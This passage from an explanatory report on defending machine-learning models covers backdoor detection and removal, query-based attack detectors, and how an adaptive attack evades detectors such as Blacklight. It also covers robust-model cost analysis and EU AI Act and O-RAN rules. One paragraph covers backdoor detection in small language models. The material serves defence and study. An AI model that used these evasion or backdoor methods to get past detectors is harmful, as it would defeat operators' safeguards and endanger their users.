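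False alarms are a problem too. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse can find a pattern that works almost perfectly for a class nobody has poisoned. In one case, the pattern for "airplane" looked like an aeroplane.

Neural Cleanse needs a list of labels, and an embedding model has none, which is the most important limitation for photo services and face checks. *BadEncoder* (2021) planted a backdoor in an image encoder, and Neural Cleanse failed to detect it in the classifiers built on that encoder. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) offers an alternative for face embeddings that pairs two models and translates embeddings between them. A face with a trigger should stand out because its embeddings from the two models don't match after translation. An attacker would have to plant matching backdoors in both models to avoid detection.

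### A search for hats and sunglasses

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) adapts the search to triggers that people can wear. The program first finds a rough pattern, much as Neural Cleanse does. It then pastes a picture of each of 50 real accessories, including sunglasses, hats and false moustaches, onto clean faces where it best fits the pattern. If an accessory makes the network identify more than 80 percent of the faces as the same person, the program reports a backdoor.

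On ten backdoored and ten clean networks, the program caught 94 percent of the backdoored ones but also flagged half of the clean ones. The 94 percent is presumably an average, since a single run on ten networks can't produce that figure. Raj and colleagues suggest that some of the false alarms are accidental backdoors, where an accessory makes a clean network misidentify people. Finding these would be useful, but it doesn't show a developer whether someone has attacked the model.

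Suppose a program detects about 90% of backdoored models but also wrongly flags half of clean ones. If 10 out of 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor, it would flag about 9 of them along with 495 clean ones. The program also assumes a fixed list of names, about 200 clean pictures, and an attacker whose trigger resembles something in the collection.

False alarm rates may also change with the way a model was trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) checks small language models for backdoors by examining how fine-tuning changed their parameters. The method wrongly flagged two of six clean models when the researchers trained them more slowly than usual. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoor in that test.

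### Inspecting activations

A developer who still has the training data can look for poison by examining how the trained model processes it. Activation clustering, a method from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, uses the values in the model's last hidden layer. The model may label both a real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow sticker "speed limit", but it relies on different features for each, so the hidden-layer values differ.

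The program takes all the examples with one label, reduces each example's values to ten numbers, and sorts the examples into two groups. It then trains a new model without one of the groups and uses it to classify that group. If the new model's classifications mostly match the labels, the group is probably clean. If the model classifies most of the examples labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, the group is probably poisoned.

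This method separated poisoned digits from clean ones with almost 100 percent accuracy, while sorting the raw pictures mostly failed. But in that test, at least 10 percent of the examples under the attacked label were poisoned. A single poisoned picture with a correct label, like those Shafahi and colleagues used, wouldn't form its own group. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) describes a newer clustering method, CCA-UD, that also handles poison with correct labels. The method tests whether the typical features of a suspicious group cause errors when added to other pictures.

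### What to do after finding poison

The quickest response is to go back to a model trained before the bad data arrived. This requires old versions of the model and a record of which data went into each one, so the signed ledger is useful here too. In a photo service, the developer would also have to recompute any embeddings that the bad model produced. In a 5G network, the logs written while the bad model was in use shouldn't go into the next training set.

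The next step is to remove the poison and retrain. With deep partition aggregation, the developer needs to retrain only the models trained on parts of the data that contained it. For an ordinary model, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues avoided starting again by giving the poisoned digits their correct labels and continuing training on those examples alone. This took 14 passes through the corrected examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. Errors fell from about a third to less than 2 percent for every digit.

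Someone who has only the finished model and some clean pictures can try to remove a backdoor using the pattern that Neural Cleanse finds. Wang, Yao and colleagues added the pattern to a fifth of a small set of clean pictures, kept the correct labels, and trained the model on the set once, which they call unlearning. The table gives percentages for four of their models. The last face model came from a different attack, which modifies a model after its original training.

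| Model | Attack success before | After training on clean pictures only | After unlearning | Accuracy before and after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 97.4 | 95.7 | 0.1 | 96.5, 92.9 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2 | 95.1 | 6.7 | 97.5, 97.9 |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0 | 93.3 | 6.1 | 95.7, 97.4 |
| Faces, 2,622 people | 99.9 | 10.9 | 3.7 | 70.8, 79.2 |

Ordinary training on clean pictures barely weakened the first three backdoors, so fine-tuning a downloaded model isn't a dependable way to clean it. Unlearning can also miss additional triggers. When the researchers planted nine triggers for the same traffic sign label, the first round of unlearning removed only one, but three rounds brought the success rate of all nine below 5 percent.

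Pruning takes less computation because it needs no further training. The developer switches off the neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered pattern. In the traffic sign model, switching off 30 percent of the neurons in one layer almost eliminated the backdoor and lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. In the face model with 2,622 people, the same treatment cut the recovered pattern's success rate to 10.1 percent, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3 percent of the time. A developer testing with only the recovered pattern would have wrongly concluded that the repair had mostly worked.

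## How can the surrounding software limit the damage?

The code around a model usually can't stop someone from fooling it, but it can make an attack slower, easier to notice or less harmful. Evtimov and colleagues, who based their advice on the deployed systems they examined at Microsoft, start from the work factor, an old idea in computer security. Perfect protection is usually impossible, so the defender adds obstacles until an attack takes more effort than it is worth. Evtimov and colleagues do not measure how much each of their suggestions helps.

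### Rejecting invalid inputs

Programmers routinely check data before using it. A website, for instance, removes characters from form entries if its database might treat them as commands. Evtimov and colleagues want inputs to models checked too, so that a driving system ignores a printed picture of a stop sign and a voice assistant rejects a recording.

Nobody can define a valid photo exactly, so developers often train another model, such as a liveness check, to screen the input. Attackers may be able to fool that model too. It may also have less data to learn from. When Evtimov and colleagues wrote in 2020, a standard dataset for detecting spoofed recordings had 18,000 utterances, while one for transcribing speech had more than 65,000. However, developers can update a separate checker quickly, without changing the main model and everything that depends on its outputs.

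In 5G, ordinary code can reject a channel report that is outside the permitted range or changes implausibly fast. This stops crude falsification, but the constant false measurements in the FGGM attack wouldn't cause sudden jumps. Strict checks also reject some honest inputs.

The operator can also accept pictures only from its own camera, which forces an attacker to use a physical object. Evtimov and colleagues consider this much more work for the attacker. A bank could photograph customers at a branch instead of accepting uploaded photos, though many customers would find that inconvenient.

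### Blocking suspicious queries

Attacks that work through repeated queries usually send many nearly identical inputs. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and checking it for series of similar inputs. They also described how an attacker could evade this defence by transforming each query so that it looks different from the last.

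A later detector, Blacklight, keeps one history for all accounts, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, hashes many short runs of pixels, and keeps 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint. If too much of the fingerprint matches an earlier picture's, the service refuses to answer. Blacklight's developers estimated that an attacker who waited for the history to be cleared each day would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

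Feng, Fawaz and colleagues found a much faster way in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). The service refuses a query when it is too similar to an earlier one. Their method uses these refusals to find out how different the queries have to be, then runs a standard attack with changes of about that size. If the service still refuses a query, the method tries another.

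They combined this method with six standard attacks and tested them on four detectors. On every dataset, each detector failed against at least one attack at least 98 percent of the time, and usually 99 or 100 percent. The table shows results for a face model that chose among 307 people and was protected by Blacklight. Success rates are based on 100 test pictures, and query counts are averages for successful attacks.

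| Attack | Goal | Standard version | Adaptive version | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Any wrong name | 0 | 96 | 211 |
| SurFree | Any wrong name | 0 | 98 | 167 |
| NES | A chosen wrong name | 0 | 100 | 7,719 |
| HSJA | A chosen wrong name | 0 | 77 | 31,512 |

The extra queries would cost an attacker only $1 to $18 at online services' prices. Changing the detectors' settings didn't solve the problem.

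### False alarms from similar pictures

Honest customers also send similar pictures, such as a burst of holiday photos or frames from a security camera. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed camera stills and ordinary photos with attack queries. With its default settings, Blacklight had an average false alarm rate of 31 percent on one dataset and 42 percent on the other. Tuning it removed the false alarms, but it then caught only 67 and 54 percent of attack queries.

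The paper's own detector caught nearly every attack query, with false alarm rates of 0 and 6 percent. The paper defines the false alarm rate in two ways, so the comparison between detectors is more reliable than the exact figures.

The new detector first finds a series of at least 15 similar queries, then examines the model's confidence in its original answer. That confidence tends to drift as an attacker's search progresses, but it should vary without a trend across harmless similar pictures. In a separate test, the detector flagged none of 300 harmless series, 100 of which came from cameras.

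Lee and colleagues report that the 2023 method failed against their detector because the changes needed to avoid detection were large enough to ruin the attack. An attacker who knows about the trend test might still weaken it, perhaps by reordering queries. The detector's speed is also a limitation, since it needed about 20 queries on average for small pictures and 45 for larger ones, while the tint attack by Cao and colleagues needed only 34 to fool an anti-spoofing model.

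A query detector can't stop a transfer attack that sends no queries to the target. It also can't protect a model that runs on customers' phones, as Ente's does, because attackers can test their own copy in private. In a 5G network, it could raise false alarms, since a phone that isn't moving may legitimately send almost the same report repeatedly.

Raff and colleagues suggest making access harder to get, for example by requiring a credit card to sign up. This discourages casual attackers but also puts off some customers.

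### Comparing frames, sensors and models

When Evtimov and colleagues tested physical attacks on video, the model's outputs varied widely between frames, with some very close to the attacker's goal and others far from it. The researchers suggest treating such inconsistency as a possible sign of an attack. The camouflage described earlier, which produced steadily growing errors, would avoid this check. Blur and bad light can also make outputs inconsistent, so the check would sometimes raise false alarms.

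Adding a second kind of sensor makes an attack harder because one object has to fool both sensors. Objects that mislead lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, are more conspicuous and harder to make than printed patterns. The designer has to pay for the extra equipment and decide what the system should do when the sensors disagree.

A 5G station could check a phone's report of its link quality against the station's own measurement of the phone's signal and the record of failed transmissions. A phone that exaggerates its link quality would probably cause many failures. One that understates it would be harder to catch, since slow transmissions usually succeed. A malicious phone can also distort the signal that the station measures.

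Evtimov and colleagues also recommend using several models that check one another. This takes extra computation and works best if the models have little in common.

### Hard limits and simpler algorithms

Ordinary code can refuse any output that breaks a fixed rule, even when the model assigns it high confidence. In the earlier power example, rescaling kept the station within its 500-milliwatt limit but left phone 5 with 60 milliwatts instead of 140.

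A guaranteed minimum for each phone would reduce that harm. With a minimum of 80 milliwatts, phone 5 would lose about 23 percent of its data rate instead of a third, if interference stayed the same. But phone 1 needs only 60 milliwatts, so the rule would waste some power even when nobody is attacking. A minimum of 100 milliwatts would use all 500 milliwatts and leave the model nothing to decide. Tighter limits generally protect better against attacks but remove more of the benefit of using a model.

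If the checks find a problem, the program can switch to a conventional algorithm. A full optimiser may be too slow for a 5G station, but serving the phones in rotation takes almost no computation and doesn't depend on their channel reports. In the FGGM study, random false reports reduced the learned scheduler's performance to chance level, so rotation would probably have done about as well.

Attackers may also trigger the fallback on purpose. If the simpler algorithm serves fewer customers, an attacker who forces the station to use it has successfully attacked availability. The fallback for a face check might be a PIN, and an attacker who has stolen the PIN would want the face check to fail.

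### Secret models and human reviewers

Keeping a model's parameters secret prevents an attacker from calculating its gradients directly. Evtimov and colleagues found that designers of machine-learning systems preferred to rely on this kind of secrecy. Such secrecy goes against the common security principle that a system should remain safe even if its design becomes public, because secrets leak and outside experts can find flaws. Google's secret-key version of Magika is a compromise, since its general design is public but its key and production parameters are not.

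Secrecy also makes query detection more useful because it forces some attackers to query the live service, though others can train a substitute or steal the model. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining regularly, for instance every quarter, so that old attacks stop working. This may help, but the altered photos from Face-Off still fooled three commercial services after two years of updates.

Human reviewers can catch errors that are obvious to a person, such as a photo of a man filed under a woman's name. If they see only the cases where the model has low confidence, they miss attacks that produce confident errors. Raff and colleagues therefore recommend checking a random sample of all decisions, which also gives an estimate of how common attacks are.

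If reviewers check 3,000 random decisions and find no attacks, the operator can be about 95 percent confident that attacks make up less than 0.1 percent of decisions, provided the reviewers would recognise an attack. In a service that makes a million decisions a day, there could still be nearly 1,000 attacks a day. Review also takes staff time and may invade customers' privacy, and people are too slow to approve 5G allocations, which must be made in a fraction of a millisecond.

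The table suggests how the safeguards could apply to a photo service and a 5G station. These are possible uses, not tested designs.

| Safeguard | Photo service | 5G station | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check inputs | Flag faces with patches or patterns on them | Reject impossible channel reports | Rejects some honest inputs |
| Limit queries | Restrict repeated searches with similar faces | Of little use, as phones must report often | Blocks some honest customers |
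| Compare sources | Use clothing and nearby photos as well as faces | Compare reports with the station's own measurements | More equipment or computation |
| Limit outputs | Ask before merging two large face groups | Cap total power and guarantee each phone a minimum | Prevents some good decisions |
| Fall back | Leave doubtful faces ungrouped | Serve phones in rotation | Worse service while it lasts |
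| Keep parameters secret | Run the model on a server | Restrict access to the trained model | Less outside scrutiny |
| Human review | Let the owner correct the groups | Audit a sample of decisions afterwards | Time and privacy |

### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Raff and colleagues offer a simple way to decide whether to use a model trained to resist attacks. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by choosing the robust model, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error caused by an attack costs c_a. The two models cost the same when:

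c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z)

On the left, the ordinary model makes its usual share of errors on normal inputs and gets every attacked input wrong. On the right, the robust model has the same error rate on both kinds of input. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = p c_a A / ( c_n(1 − p) + c_a p )

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to z = pA. If an ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of its inputs are attacked, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model is worth using only if it is at least 94.05 percent accurate.

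If an adversarial error does 100 times as much harm, z = 0.95 / 1.99, or about 0.48. The robust model could then be about 48 percentage points less accurate on normal inputs, getting fewer than half of them right, and still do less harm overall.

It therefore matters a great deal how much more harm an attack does than an ordinary error. In a photo library, a face in the wrong group is about equally annoying whether an attacker or an ordinary error put it there. In a bank's face check, an ordinary error usually means a customer has to try again, while an attack may empty an account.

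However, Raff and colleagues' analysis overstates the benefit of robust training. They say they assume that a robust model stops every attack, although their formula assumes it makes errors on attacked inputs at the same rate as on ordinary ones. Real robust models make far more errors under attack. On CIFAR-10, for example, the best dependable one classifies only about 74 percent of attacked pictures correctly.

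A more realistic version uses a separate figure, r, for the share of attacked inputs that the robust model gets right. The robust model then costs less overall if:

c_a / c_n > (1 − p)z / (p r)

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are attacks and the robust model is 8 percentage points less accurate on normal inputs, close to the average loss Bunzel found on CIFAR-10. The table shows how much more harm an adversarial error must do than an ordinary one for the robust model to be the better choice.

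| Attacked inputs the robust model gets right | Cost ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 87 percent (its accuracy on normal inputs) | 9.1 |
| 74 percent | 10.7 |
| 20 percent | 39.6 |
| None | Never worth it |

An attacker who makes larger changes than those used in training can push a system towards the bottom of the table.

The formula also assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, which makes robust training look more useful than it is. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 percent of the time. At that rate, even a robust model that stopped every attack would need a cost ratio of 24 to be worthwhile.

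The share of attacks isn't fixed either. Few attacks are on record, but criminals who find a method that works will probably use it more. An estimate of p made before they do would be too low.

None of these figures includes the computation needed for training. Raff and colleagues say a robust model can need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much, compared with the roughly ninefold increase per training step that Bartoldson and colleagues reported. Raff and colleagues advise most companies to improve the surrounding system first, but say that governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' products should assess the risk of attacks on their models and make the riskiest ones more robust.

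### What the EU AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial inputs and tampering with pretrained components. Developers may use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust. If a system keeps learning in use, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs.

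These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, set new dates. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. High-risk systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

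Many of the systems discussed here may never be covered. Annex III excludes face checks used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be, and a private photo library probably falls outside it too. AI used in critical digital infrastructure counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component. The 2026 amendment excludes systems meant only for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, so it probably excludes most models that allocate 5G capacity.

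Article 15 also sets no minimum level of robust accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulty of applying its legal terms to machine learning. Companies that follow the EU's official "harmonised" standards will be presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover, but most of the standards don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one, on quality management, had come out.

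### Technical standards for AI and O-RAN

The European standards body ETSI published a separate standard in December 2025, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. It covers deployed systems that use deep neural networks. According to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, data poisoning is among the risks the standard recognises. ETSI (2025) announced an earlier version in April of that year, with 13 main principles divided into 72 more specific ones, covering five phases of a system's life.

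The standard has been valid in Estonia since 31 December 2025. The Estonian standards body's entry for it, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), doesn't link it to any EU directive or regulation. The standard offers companies useful guidance, but following it therefore doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply with the AI Act.

For open mobile networks, the main rules come from the industry. O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) reports that ETSI and the North American standards body ATIS published the alliance's four main security documents in 2025. One is ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025). As described earlier, the alliance's mandatory requirements include signed applications and data poisoning prevention.

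The requirements that Deutsche Telekom (2023) described for the controller that runs xApps focus on secure interfaces and on checking each xApp's identity and permissions. These checks can keep out an unauthorised xApp or stop an approved one from changing data it shouldn't. They can't detect a false channel report or a backdoor in an approved xApp.

*Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* found that the O-RAN Alliance's guidance only partly addressed the security of the network's control functions and left gaps in how operators buy and install third-party xApps. The *Open RAN Security Report* from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists AI poisoning as an open challenge. The alliance has continued to add requirements, and its *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) includes security tests for radio units, but these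 tests don't cover the models that help control the units.
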